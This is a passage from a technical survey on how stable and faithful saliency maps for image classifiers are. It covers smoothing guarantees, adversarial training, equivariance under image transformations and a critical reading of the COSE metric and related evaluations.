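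Repetto and colleagues conclude that current methods generally lack robustness to both kinds of change. The contrast results are the strongest evidence for this, since accuracy barely changed. The JPEG compression and speckle results are weaker evidence because many of the predictions changed, and a map should change when the prediction does. An evaluator could avoid this problem by scoring only the images whose prediction stayed the same.

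### Why such small changes are enough

The gradient at an image is perpendicular to the surface of all images with the same logit. Moving along this surface leaves the logit unchanged but turns the gradient wherever the surface curves. On a surface that curves like a circle of radius 0.1, a step of 0.05 turns the gradient by about 29 degrees. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 150,527 independent directions lie along the surface and only one leads off it, so an attacker has many directions to choose from. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) describes the weakness in these terms and treats robustness as a local Lipschitz condition on the map.

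Yeh and colleagues put a number on it. If the second derivatives of the logit never exceed $L$ near the image, the gradient map can change by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work this out for a model with one unit, $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$. Its gradient map is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$, which always points along $w$, so only the slope $H'$ can vary. The slope changes no faster than the largest second derivative of $H$ allows, and therefore

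$$\|M(x')-M(x)\| \le \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

They derive a similar limit for Integrated Gradients that also depends on the distance from the image to the baseline. A ReLU has no finite second derivative at its corner, so the limit is infinite there, as in the two-pixel example, and a deep network has many such corners.

### Making the maps more stable

Each factor in that formula suggests a defence. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* lists those researchers have used for gradient maps: smoother activation functions, weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), direct penalties on second derivatives, and averaging gradients over noise.

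Softplus, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta s})$, is a common smooth replacement for the ReLU, and its second derivative never exceeds $\beta/4$. In the two-pixel model, the ReLU's weights are $w = (3, 1)$, so $\|w\|^2 = 10$. With $\beta=10$, a step of 0.05 can therefore change the map by at most 1.25. The map actually moves from (2.19, 1.73) to (1.13, 1.38), a distance of 1.12, compared with 3.16 for the ReLU. The smooth model's output differs from the original's by at most 0.07. But if someone uses softplus only to draw the map, the map describes the smooth model, not the one that made the prediction.

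Adversarial training permanently changes the model. At each step, it searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the model's loss, and trains on the changed image. Yeh and colleagues report that this lowered the max-sensitivity of gradient times input on MNIST from 2.32 to 0.21. Their paper describes scaling maps to length 1, but two such maps can be at most 2 apart. The 2.32 therefore can't come from that scaling, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge.

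Bhusal and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes maps more stable when they add noise to the image, but worsens relative output stability. They then added a smoothing block early in the network that blurs each grid of activations, mixes the blurred grids and adds the result back to the originals. The table gives results for the gradient, and lower relative output stability values are better. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

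| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative output stability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Relative output stability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Relative output stability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

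Smoothing recovered most of the loss on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none on CIFAR-10, where the improvement was 0.01. With Gaussian blur as the smoothing filter, the ordinary model still had the best score on all three datasets, but a version with a median filter beat it on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette. For Integrated Gradients with smoothing on CIFAR-10, the paper gives 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another. This difference of 0.20 is larger than the improvement from smoothing for the gradient on either CIFAR-10 (0.01) or ImageNette (0.11).

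The worsening under adversarial training may come partly from how relative output stability is calculated. The measure divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, which adversarial training is meant to limit. If the map changes by 1.0 with and without adversarial training, but the logit change shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3, the score worsens from 2.5 to 3.3 even though the map is no less stable.

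Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students to rate gradient maps from the three kinds of model. Average trust in the classification rose from 2.02 out of 5 with ordinary training to 3.08 with adversarial training, and to 3.14 when smoothing was added. The students couldn't see what the models used, so these ratings measure plausibility. Accuracy on ImageNette fell by almost 30 percentage points, a large loss in exchange for clearer maps.

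### What the guarantees cover

Averaging over random noise, as SmoothGrad does, gives a guarantee without retraining. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad maps are Lipschitz, meaning that for any two images

$$\|\hat M(x)-\hat M(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2, \qquad L=\frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

Here $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the size of the largest gradient and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The number of pixels doesn't appear, which makes the result useful for large images.

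The constant looks too small, though, if $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the largest length of the gradient. For $f(x)=|x|$, the gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and averaging over noise turns the jump into a slope of about $0.8/\sigma$, more than the $0.5/\sigma$ in the formula. A constant of $0.8\,\nabla f_{\max}/\sigma$ is large enough. With this constant, a step of 0.05 in the two-pixel model with $\sigma=0.15$ can change the map by at most 0.96. The map actually changes from (1.75, 1.58) to (1.37, 1.46), a distance of 0.40.

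The guarantee applies to the exact average over all possible noise. Software averages a limited number of noisy copies of the image, so the map a user sees also varies by chance, as the medical results suggest. The guarantee also does not ensure that the map is correct, since a map that is the same for every image satisfies it with $L=0$.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" to describe the prediction rather than the map. It treats an explanation as a set of features. The stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the model receives that set plus up to $r$ other features, and a rate of 1 is called hard stability. An estimate from 1,000 independent random additions is within about four percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. LIME and SHAP explanations that largely overlapped could have very different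 rates. A guarantee on this rate doesn't limit how far the map moves when the image changes.

### When the model itself is unstable

All these measures count a change in the map as a fault, but a low stability score may reflect instability in the model. As the first section explained, an accurate map of an unstable model has to change, and a defence that keeps the map from changing hides the instability. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* uses the smoothness of the model to derive lower limits on how often several methods, including SHAP, give similar explanations for similar inputs.

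Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this objection against their own measure. They imagine a classifier that relies partly on background noise, to a degree that varies from image to image. Someone debugging the classifier would want the map to show the noise, but someone using the classifier to learn about the object in the image would want only the features it uses consistently, and would need a map even more stable than the classifier.

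A theorem by Yeh and colleagues limits this objection. Suppose one image's map implies that covering a dog's ear will lower the logit by 2.0, while the map of a nearly identical image implies a drop of 0.5. If covering the ear has about the same effect on both images, at least one map is wrong by about 0.75 or more. In general, if the maps of similar images differ much more than the model's outputs do, on both the original and the altered images, some of the maps must be wrong about the effect of large changes.

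A plain gradient, however, describes only the effect of tiny changes. In the two-pixel model, (3, 2) and (0, 1) are both exactly right in this sense, each at its own image. A user would be wrong to read (3, 2) as the effect of removing pixel 1. Setting that pixel to black lowers the output by only 0.1, while the gradient implies 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The objection therefore holds when the gradient is used to describe slopes, but not when it is used to identify which parts of the image are necessary for the prediction.

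### Choosing neighbours by the model's output

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate the method's instability from the model's by changing which images count as neighbours. They require the logit of the predicted class, $F_y$, to be similar as well as the image:

$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta, \qquad \|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho$$

Their score, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the original map and the maps of such neighbours:

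$$\mathrm{OSR}(x)=\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\big[\|M(x)-M(\tilde x)\|_2\big]$$

They object that random noise makes poor neighbours. In their example, uniform noise of up to 0.05 changed the predicted class about half the time, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it 85% of the time. They instead generated neighbours with a GAN, a pair of networks in which one makes images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They trained a separate GAN for each image they tested, using about 1,500 copies of that image. An extra term in the training loss dealt with the logit. Training took about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

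They then compared well-trained models with versions trained for only one or two passes through the data. The good models were 99.1% accurate on MNIST, 83.9% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on chest X-rays. The bad ones reached about 69%, 56.9% and 76.5%. An existing sensitivity measure ranked the attribution methods differently for the good and bad models. On CIFAR-10, for instance, Integrated Gradients came last with the good model and fourth with the bad one. OSR gave the same order for both, which Kiourti and colleagues take as evidence that it measures the attribution method rather than the model.

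A constant order of methods across models is weak evidence for that. The formula uses the maps' original values, so a method that always produces small numbers scores well on any model, and differences in scale between methods could alone keep the order constant. A map that is the same for every image would also rank first on every model.

The neighbours are doubtful too. A GAN that sees 1,500 copies of one picture learns nothing about how real pictures vary. It learns to copy, and its images differ from the original through copying errors and the pull of the logit term. As printed, that term is

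$$\mathcal L_y=\begin{cases}|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)-\delta| & \text{if } F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)<\delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\delta=5$, the value used for the example images, a perfect copy has a loss of 5 and an image whose logit is 6 lower has a loss of 0. The term therefore favors logit drops of at least 5, while the text describes a drop of at most 5. The generated images plotted in the paper do stay within the limit, so another part of the training, or a difference between the code and the formula, may explain this.

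Even a gap of 5 is large. If the other logits stay the same, it divides the odds of the predicted class against any other class by about 148, so the model's outputs for two such images are not very similar.

A model can produce similar logits for different reasons. The two-pixel model outputs 1.0 for both (0.2, 0.9) and (0.13, 1.0), but the ReLU contributes only to the first output. The gradient map correctly changes between the two inputs, and OSR would count that change as a fault. Agarwal and colleagues built their representation measure for this case. Kiourti and colleagues used small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16 for the X-rays, so it is unknown whether their constant order would appear with larger or newer models.

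### Smooth maps and faithful maps

SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness in these experiments and lowest for fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues measured fidelity as the correlation between the scores of a set of pixels and the drop in the logit when a baseline replaces those pixels. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust but had higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether robustness and fidelity trade off against each other.

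We can't tell that from this comparison, because the methods differ in more than smoothness. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input multiply by the pixel's value, while SmoothGrad doesn't when it averages plain gradients. In the linear model with weights (3, 1) and image (0.2, 0.9), SmoothGrad gives (3, 1) for every image, which is perfectly stable and matches the exact slope. But blacking out the pixels one at a time lowers the output by 0.6 and 0.9, so the correlation with SmoothGrad's scores is −1, while Integrated Gradients gets 1. Smoothing has no effect in this model, so SmoothGrad comes last only because it doesn't multiply by the pixel's value. For this reason, Yeh and colleagues advise comparing maps that use the multiplier separately from maps that don't.

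They also compared each method with its own smoothed version, which is a fairer comparison. Infidelity in the table is the average squared error when the map is used to predict the effect of a substantial change to the image, so lower is better.

| Dataset and method | Max-sensitivity, plain | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient without the multiplier | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
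| CIFAR-10, gradient with the multiplier | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient with the multiplier | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation with the multiplier | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In Yeh and colleagues' table, smoothing never made infidelity worse, but the gain on ImageNet is tiny. The table also shows two ties, although the text says smoothing improved both scores for every method and dataset. Their theorem gives conditions under which smoothing must improve infidelity, but the printed condition is too loose. It allows a constant $C_1$ of up to 0.71, but the factor $1/(1-2\sqrt{C_1})$ in the bound is negative once $C_1$ exceeds 0.25.

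One of their examples shows how smoothing can help. It uses a function of two inputs whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow bands. At (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that the second input is irrelevant. Yet raising that input by 4, to 15.9, increases the output from 16 to 18. Averaged over a wide area, the gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5), and a slope of 0.5 over a change of 4 gives the increase of 2.

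Too much averaging makes a saliency map less faithful to the model. When Yeh and colleagues widened the noise on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. At the extreme, the average covers so many different images that the map is nearly the same for every image.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed, and that the real conflict is between being right at one image and being right on average nearby. The two-pixel ReLU model shows this conflict in numbers, if the maps have to predict what happens when pixel 1 turns black:

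| Image | Actual drop in output | Drop implied by the gradient | Drop implied by SmoothGrad, σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| (0.15, 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

SmoothGrad halves the gradient's error on the first image and has a lower average squared error across the two images. On the second image, the gradient is exactly right, but SmoothGrad assigns importance to a pixel that has no effect.

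## Ordinary image transformations and the COSE metric

Flipping, shifting or brightening a photograph of a bird does not change what it shows, so a good classifier gives it the same label. Such changes can alter almost every pixel and are much larger than the noise in most stability tests, but an evaluator can say in advance how the saliency map should change. If the brightness or colour changes, the map should stay the same (invariance). If the image is flipped, shifted or rotated, the map should be transformed in the same way (equivariance).

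### Undoing the change before comparing

If $g$ is a geometric change and $M(x)$ is the map of image $x$, equivariance means

$$M(g(x)) = g(M(x))$$

An evaluator can test both properties with one procedure:

1. Classify the original image and compute its map.
2. Transform the image and check that the predicted class is still the same.
3. Compute the map of the transformed image for that class.
4. If the change was geometric, apply the reverse change to the new map. If it affected only brightness or colour, leave the new map alone.
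5. Compare the two maps, leaving out any pixels that the change pushed out of the frame.

Skipping step 4 can make a perfectly consistent method look inconsistent. Suppose a row of four pixels has the saliency map (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the flipped row has the map (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0). Comparing the maps directly gives a rank correlation of −1, while flipping the second map back first gives 1.

Rotations and fractional shifts require interpolation between pixels, which can change a saliency map even when the explanation hasn't changed. If a map of independent noise is shifted half a pixel horizontally and vertically and then back, with linear interpolation both times, its correlation with the original is only 0.67. For a smooth map, the correlation barely drops. Flips, quarter turns and shifts by whole pixels don't require interpolation.

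Saliency maps shouldn't always be required to be invariant to brightness either. In the linear model with weights (3, 1) and image (0.2, 0.9), brightening both pixels by 0.1 changes the Integrated Gradients map from (0.6, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.0). Both maps correctly show how much each pixel contributes to the output relative to a black image.

### When a map has to move with the image

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, treat these tests in general terms. They start with a model whose output stays exactly the same under a group $\mathcal G$ of symmetries, such as all shifts in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. An explanation that describes such a model faithfully should respect the same symmetries. For saliency maps, they measure this with the average similarity

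$$\mathrm{Equiv}_{\mathcal G}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}s\big(M(g(x)),\,g(M(x))\big)$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and a score of 1 means perfect equivariance. If the group is too large to go through, a random sample of symmetries gives an estimate.

For some methods, no experiment is necessary. A flip or a wrap-around shift only rearranges pixels, so a permutation matrix $P$ describes it. If $f(Px)=f(x)$ for every image, differentiating both sides gives $P^{\top}\nabla f(Px)=\nabla f(x)$, and therefore

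$$\nabla f(Px)=P\,\nabla f(x)$$

Rearranging the image rearranges its gradient map in the same way. The same holds for Integrated Gradients if the transformation leaves the baseline unchanged. An all-black baseline stays the same, but a horizontal flip changes one that is black on the left and white on the right.

Brightness changes don't rearrange pixels, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. If a model's output stays the same whenever every pixel value doubles, then by the chain rule, the gradient at the brighter image is half as large. The pixels keep their ranking by saliency, so an evaluator should normalise the two maps before comparing them.

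Crabbé and van der Schaar checked this on heart recordings, molecules, 3D point clouds, film reviews and small pictures of clothing. Several methods were equivariant, as the theory predicts. Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, was not equivariant, because it uses random baselines. In one example, a network gave a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after a shift, but the two Gradient SHAP maps clearly differed. Based on these experiments, Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend using only baselines that the symmetries leave unchanged.

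They also prove that averaging explanations over all the symmetries makes any explanation invariant. For a saliency map, the software has to move each map back to the original position before averaging. *Playing the Network Backward* includes an option of this kind:

$$M_N(x)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}T_n^{-1}\big[M(T_n x)\big]$$

The method averages over 50 copies of the image, each with a random rotation of up to 10 degrees, a shift of up to 5% of the image and, half the time, a flip. The result is only approximately equivariant, partly because two 10-degree rotations make a 20-degree one, which is outside the range. *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, uses a similar average over small transformations to suppress patterns that come from the network's architecture. A high equivariance score is weak evidence in favour of methods that average this way, since the averaging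 produces a high score almost automatically.

### Models that are only nearly invariant

Real classifiers' outputs rarely stay exactly the same when an image is transformed, and the guarantee can fail badly even when they change only slightly. Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked a network during training and found that its predictions stayed almost invariant to rotations and reflections while its gradients lost their equivariance. Networks trained on randomly shifted images behaved similarly. In their last guideline, they therefore warn that a method's good score on an invariant model doesn't carry over to a nearly invariant one.

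A model's gradient can change a lot even when its output barely changes. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x_1)$ to the output changes it by at most 0.01, but can change the gradient by up to 10.

Vision transformers break the symmetry by design, because one that cuts an image into 16 × 16 patches will cut a bird differently if the bird moves by eight pixels. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) prove that their form of LRP is equivariant if the network's calculations at every depth move exactly with the image. They point out that Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, doesn't meet this condition, because the windows stay fixed to the frame. When they shifted images by whole windows, Swin's internal values drifted slightly. The rank correlation between HiLRP maps was about 0.90 and fell as the drift increased. For gradient maps, the correlation was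 0.41 to 0.61. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that HiLRP follows the model's calculations, although its higher correlation could be partly due to smoother maps.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues point out in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) that a model can also give the same label for different reasons when an image is transformed. In one example, a classifier still correctly labels a photograph of a motorcycle after the photograph is shifted, but the saliency map moves from the motorcycle to the road. If the map is right, the problem is in the classifier.

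To correct such faults, they retrained the classifier. For each training image, they searched for a small set of regions sufficient for the model to recognise the class, then trained the model to rely on the matching regions after the image was transformed. On ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, the stability of the selected regions under flips rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 93.3%. Two older training methods that align gradient-based maps left stability at 0.14 and 0.13. The evaluation used the same kind of region search as the training, which probably favoured the new method. Still, the search was the same before and after retraining, so the change in results must come from the model.

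### Which methods are steadiest

In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen (2023) compared the stability of maps with the stability of predictions. They strengthened each transformation step by step until the probability of the correct class had fallen by at least 10% on average. At each step, they recorded that probability and the correlation between the maps. They then divided the area under the correlation curve by the area under the probability curve. A score below 1 means that the map changed faster than the prediction. The table gives some of their results for 391 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. The LRP results use a combination of rules that passes back only positive contributions in the convolutional layers.

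| Method | Brightness | Saturation | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Deconvolution | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| LRP, positive contributions | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Guided Backpropagation is among the most stable methods here, but its stability is no reason to trust it, since an edge detector would probably score high too. Tětková and Hansen found that Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution did poorly when they blacked out the highest-scoring pixels, while the LRP variants did well. But Sixt and colleagues proved that maps of different classes converge under the positive-only LRP rule, so that rule's stability is also suspect.

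Training on transformed images made almost no difference to the maps' stability, which suggests that a classifier's tolerance of transformations does not necessarily carry over to its explanations.

### How COSE combines two tests

An equivariance test alone can't detect a map that ignores the model. COSE, short for consistency-sensitivity, adds pairs of maps that ought to differ. Daroya and colleagues sort the pairs by whether the model's predicted class changed:

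| What changed | Predicted class | How the maps are compared | Where the pair counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, colour, contrast, blur or sharpness | Same | Directly | Consistency |
| Flip, shift or rotation | Same | After undoing the change | Consistency |
| Any of these image changes | Different | As above | Sensitivity |
| The model, replaced by an earlier version of itself | Different | Directly | Sensitivity |
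| The model, replaced by an earlier version of itself | Same | Not compared | Nowhere |

Consistency is the average SSIM over its $N$ pairs, and sensitivity is the average of $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ over its $K$ pairs. Writing $M$ for the original map and $M'$ for the other one, moved back if necessary, the formulas are

$$C=\frac1N\sum_{\text{same class}}\mathrm{SSIM}(M,M'), \qquad R=\frac1K\sum_{\text{different class}}\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(M,M')\big)$$

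$$\mathrm{COSE}=\frac{2CR}{C+R}\times100\%$$

The last formula is the harmonic mean, which stays low unless both numbers are high. With a consistency of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.5, COSE is $0.8/1.3=61.5\%$, compared with an ordinary average of 65%. A map that is constant for every image and model has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0, while its ordinary average is 50%.

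The earlier versions of the model are checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. Daroya and colleagues prefer them to random weights because they doubt that anyone can predict how a map should respond when part of a network's weights are randomized. A checkpoint is a model that a user might really have, and its accuracy is known, so an evaluator can see whether the maps approach their final form as the model improves.

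For one example image, Daroya and colleagues give the difference, $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$, between the final map and the maps at earlier stages:

| Method | 0% trained | 10% trained | 30% trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Grad-CAM's map steadily approaches its final form during training, while SmoothGrad's and Integrated Gradients' maps stop getting closer after the first 10%. Noise may explain this difference, since two noisy maps can't become very similar however alike the models are. Checkpoints also share a weakness with partly randomised networks, because the models were pre-trained on ImageNet and an early checkpoint may already respond strongly to the object. A correct map would then mark the object from the start.

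### The COSE results

Daroya and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on eight types of model and five datasets. The models used two convolutional architectures (ResNet50 and ConvNeXt) and two transformer architectures (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). The datasets contained everyday objects (Caltech101 and CIFAR-10), 200 bird species, satellite images and flowers. Three of the methods are variants of ones already described. BlurIG replaces the straight line in Integrated Gradients with a path from a blurred image to the sharp one, Guided IG adapts the path to avoid noisy pixels, and Grad-CAM++ weights the grids in Grad-CAM with higher derivatives.

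They trained the models on the same 13 kinds of transformation that they used in the test, so that every test image would resemble images the model had seen. Some of these transformations are hardly ordinary, such as turning the image upside down, rotating it by up to 135 degrees and making it almost black.

The overall scores below come from Daroya and colleagues. The middle columns average their published scores over the five datasets.

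| Method | Overall | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 | Overall with rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66% | 58.5% | 63.8% | 66.6% | 68.7% | 77.84% |
| BlurIG | 63.23% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 65.6% | 66.0% | 62.91% |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.33% | 54.3% | 61.4% | 63.4% | 65.6% | 59.60% |
| LIME | 60.11% | 58.0% | 59.6% | 61.9% | 61.1% | 66.88% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94% | 53.7% | 56.5% | 59.0% | 61.3% | 58.65% |
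| Guided IG | 54.73% | 50.6% | 55.7% | 52.6% | 58.4% | 56.03% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59% | 42.9% | 63.4% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 56.41% |

Grad-CAM had the highest score in 65% of the combinations of model and dataset, and BlurIG in 22.5%. Grad-CAM's overall lead was only 1.4 percentage points when similarity was measured with SSIM. With rank correlation instead, the lead grew to 11 points and LIME became the runner-up.

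Daroya and colleagues also conclude that saliency methods explain transformers better than convolutional networks, and suggest that this is because a transformer can combine information from the whole image in every layer. They write that transformers had the higher average for every method and dataset. Averaging the rows of their table gives one exception, Guided IG on flowers, where convolutional networks average 56.8% and transformers 56.3%. ConvNeXt also beats both transformers with Grad-CAM++ on all five datasets, so much of the gap for that method comes from ResNet50. Four architectures are too few to separate the effect of attention from the effects of their other differences.

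Pre-training with or without labels made little difference, and neither did using larger versions of ResNet50 and ViT-B/16.

On their project page, Daroya and colleagues say that most methods do worse with changes of colour and brightness than with geometric changes. Tětková and Hansen found the opposite. The two studies used different methods and similarity scores. They also differed in the strength of the transformations, which Tětková and Hansen kept mild, while the COSE test included nearly black images. The disagreement shows that we can't safely rank transformations in general without stating their strength.

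### What a COSE score of 50% means

If a method's maps have the same average SSIM, $s$, whether or not the prediction changes, then consistency is $s$, sensitivity is $1-s$ and COSE is $2s(1-s)$, which is at most 50%. A score above 50% therefore means that the maps differed more, on average, in the pairs where the prediction changed.

All seven overall scores exceed 50%, but a method could achieve this just because its maps respond to how much the image changed. Strong transformations are more likely to change the label, and they probably change the map more too. Comparing pairs with the same transformation at the same strength would remove this explanation.

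The constants in SSIM can also give unrelated maps a respectable COSE score. As an earlier example showed, uncorrelated noise with equal means and a variance of 0.01 has an SSIM of 0.6 under the constants that Daroya and colleagues print. If every pair of maps had this SSIM, consistency would be 0.6, sensitivity 0.4 and COSE 48%, which is higher than Grad-CAM's score with ResNet50 on the bird dataset. With the usual constants, the same noise would have a COSE of about 8%.

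The published scores may still be right, because the code may use different constants from the formula in the paper. One published example suggests that it does. SmoothGrad's maps of a satellite image and its upside-down copy had an SSIM of only 0.12. For uncorrelated maps with equal means, the printed $C_2$ of 0.03 would give such a low value only if the variance were about 0.11, which is high for a saliency map. Negative covariance or different means could also lower the score, so anyone relying on the absolute numbers should check the constants in the released code.

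### Must the map change when the label does?

In Daroya and colleagues' main example, a network correctly labels a photograph as a flamingo. After a transformation, the network labels it an ibis, and the Grad-CAM map changes. They count this as a success, but both labels are birds, so the evidence for either is likely to be on the bird.

Here is an invented case in which each region of a photograph adds a known amount to each logit, and a slight darkening changes the label:

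| Region | Flamingo, before | Ibis, before | Flamingo, after | Ibis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Legs | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Background | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Logit | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The map for the predicted class is (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) before the transformation and (1.7, 1.1, 0.1) after it. The two labels were almost tied, so a tiny change reversed them. COSE would give the method a low sensitivity because the maps are nearly the same, even though both are correct. It would count a fall in the winning probability from 99% to 51% as no change, because the predicted label stays the same.

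The map would change if it were contrastive, meaning that it showed why the model chose the winning class over the losing one. Subtracting the losing class's values from the winning class's gives (0.2, −0.1, 0) before the darkening and (−0.1, 0.2, 0) after, so the region that decides the label moves from the neck to the legs. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?" and adapts Grad-CAM to answer the second. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) includes a similar distinction in its classification of saliency maps, and one of its examples contrasts a sports car with a taxi, two classes that share most of their features. Requiring a map to change with the label suits contrastive maps much better than ordinary ones.

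*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) treats similarity between an image's maps for different labels as a fault in ordinary maps. It computes maps of one image for the model's two most likely labels and measures the overlap between their top 5% of pixels. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50%, which is lenient because unrelated maps would overlap by about 5%. Most of the five methods it tested, all from the Grad-CAM family, failed on several convolutional networks.

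Their remedy removes what the target class shares with the classes that the model most often confuses with it. If $\gamma$ is the gradient for the target class and $\bar\gamma$ is the average gradient for the confused classes, they keep

$$\gamma^{\perp}=\gamma-\frac{\langle\gamma,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

Suppose one grid in the network responds to a bird's shape and another to pink feathers. If $\gamma=(2,1)$ and $\bar\gamma=(2,0)$, the remainder is (0, 1), and the new map shows only the pink feathers. This map helps tell a flamingo from an ibis, but it poorly explains why the model predicted a flamingo, since the bird's shape also raised the flamingo logit.

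Williamson and colleagues say that maps for an aeroplane and a barbell should differ more than maps for a terrier and a poodle. But even unrelated labels can share evidence if the photograph shows only one object, because the model has little else to base its second prediction on. Images with two objects, like those in Yona and Greenfeld's experiments, would make a fairer test.

### Do coarse maps gain an advantage?

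Coarse maps have an advantage in the consistency half of COSE. Daroya and colleagues show one transformed image from each of five datasets. For these images, the SSIM between the two maps averages 0.91 for Grad-CAM++, 0.86 for Grad-CAM and 0.36 for Integrated Gradients. Five selected images are weak evidence, but Grad-CAM also had the highest average consistency in the full experiment.

Smoothing tends to make saliency maps more alike. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) proves a lower bound on the cosine similarity between two maps that are each averaged over a region of nearby images. The bound rises with the size of the region, but the actual similarity may not rise with every increase in size. Blurring a map over neighbouring pixels often has a similar effect, but the proof doesn't cover it.

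Sensitivity is meant to cancel this advantage by giving a low score to maps that hardly change. For example, if Grad-CAM++ had a consistency of 0.9, its overall COSE of 54.6% would require a sensitivity of only 0.39, so some coarse maps do score poorly. Coarseness alone clearly doesn't guarantee a high score under rank correlation either. Replacing SSIM with rank correlation helps Grad-CAM and LIME the most, which both assign scores to whole regions, but Grad-CAM++ gains less than two points.

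The clearest failure is on the bird dataset, where Grad-CAM with ResNet50 scored only 44.01%, compared with 60.05% for Integrated Gradients. Daroya and colleagues attribute this to Grad-CAM's large highlighted areas, which can't pick out the details that separate one species from another. The metric may also explain part of the low score. Every class in this dataset is a bird, so a map that marks the bird for both the old and the new label scores lower on sensitivity even if it is correct.

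Neither explanation is complete. Swin-T's last grid usually has the same 7 × 7 size as ResNet50's, yet Grad-CAM scored 62.51% with Swin-T on the same bird images. An evaluator could test how much resolution matters by shrinking every method's maps to the same grid before computing COSE.

### Do the same regions move the prediction and the map?

COSE measures the model's behaviour only by whether the label changed. Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, measures how much the prediction changes and examines which parts of the image cause the change. If hiding a bird's head strongly affects the prediction, it should also strongly affect the saliency map.

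The test divides an image into regions and hides random combinations of them. Let $m_i$ be a mask with a 1 for each region that stays visible and a 0 for each hidden one. Let $\Delta P_i$ be the resulting change in the model's confidence, and $\rho_i$ the rank correlation between the maps before and after. Region $k$ gets two scores:

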